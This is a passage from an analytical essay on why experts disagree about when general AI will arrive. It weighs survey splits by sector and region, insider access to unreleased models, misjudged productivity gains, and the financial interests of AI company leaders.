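Field's survey allows a rough comparison by type of work. On whether existing paradigms can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The safety researchers' average stands out, but it probably comes from just seven people, because all nine of their averages in the survey are whole numbers divided by seven (3.57 is 25/7). Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the fellowship that funded the study. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. With so few people, the small gap between industry and academia isn't meaningful, and people in industry don't necessarily work at companies that build the largest models.

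Region also seems to matter. AI Impacts found that people who did their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. The result doesn't show whether this was because they had learned different things, worked in different places or understood the question differently.

Access to unreleased models is a more promising explanation, because people with access have evidence that others don't. But insiders don't all see the same evidence either, since OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller speedup than Anthropic's.

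People who use a model every day can still misjudge its effect. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial from 2025 in which METR found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since and may well save time now, but people's estimates of how much could still be badly wrong. This is a reason to be careful with the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported.

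Where researchers work probably affects what they expect from the next year or two, because insiders can see results that others can't. It explains less of the disagreement about whether deep learning is enough in principle for general intelligence, since people with the same training and access disagree about that too.

### Interests

The leaders of AI companies benefit when people believe that general intelligence is close. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work, and talented people will want to join it. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that also made the company sound important. Founders pursuing other approaches benefit when investors doubt that LLMs will be enough. LeCun could hardly have raised so much money for AMI Labs without that doubt. Academics who can't afford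 to train the largest models also have a reason to hope that progress depends on new ideas, which they can contribute.

These interests are real, but in several cases the belief came first. Legg published his forecast of human-level AI in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. LeCun was already saying that scaling LLMs would not lead to human-level AI while he worked for Meta, which was building LLMs. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join a company that tries to build it, so jobs and opinions would be linked even if nobody had ever changed their opinion to suit an employer. Some leaders also say things that don't obviously help them. Hassabis, who runs one of the largest laboratories, thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs.

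A company can bet heavily on AGI without thinking it is likely, even though spending is riskier than talk because the company loses money if it is wrong. If success would be worth $2 trillion, a 10% chance of it is worth $200 billion, so spending $100 billion makes sense. Companies may also spend because they fear that a competitor will get there first. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies with the boldest forecasts are often the ones investing the most, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Likewise, investors in AMI Labs may think LeCun is probably wrong but invest because they would profit enormously if he were right.

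Having a stake in a view probably leads researchers to make public statements more extreme than their private beliefs, and may make them slower to give the view up. There is little direct evidence of how large either effect is.

People can have a motive to say something that is also true, so their motive doesn't settle whether they are right. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within five years with 95% probability if it were coming, and with 90% probability if it were not. Someone who had put the chance of AGI within five years at 30% should raise it to about 31% after hearing the prediction. The executive's motive means the prediction provides almost no evidence, but it doesn't make AGI any less likely. By Todd's count, company heads have so far predicted AI progress better than most people who have no such financial interest in it.

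Motive matters even less when people can check the argument. Anyone can refit Hoffmann's scaling law or test whether a model has learned the rules of a board game, and the result doesn't depend on who stands to profit. Motive matters most when the evidence is secret, as with the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed. Readers then have to trust the people who saw the evidence, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who finds the case for rapid self-improvement much stronger, also wants far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access like that of its own employees. A few more people would then see the evidence, but everyone else would still have to take their word for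 it.
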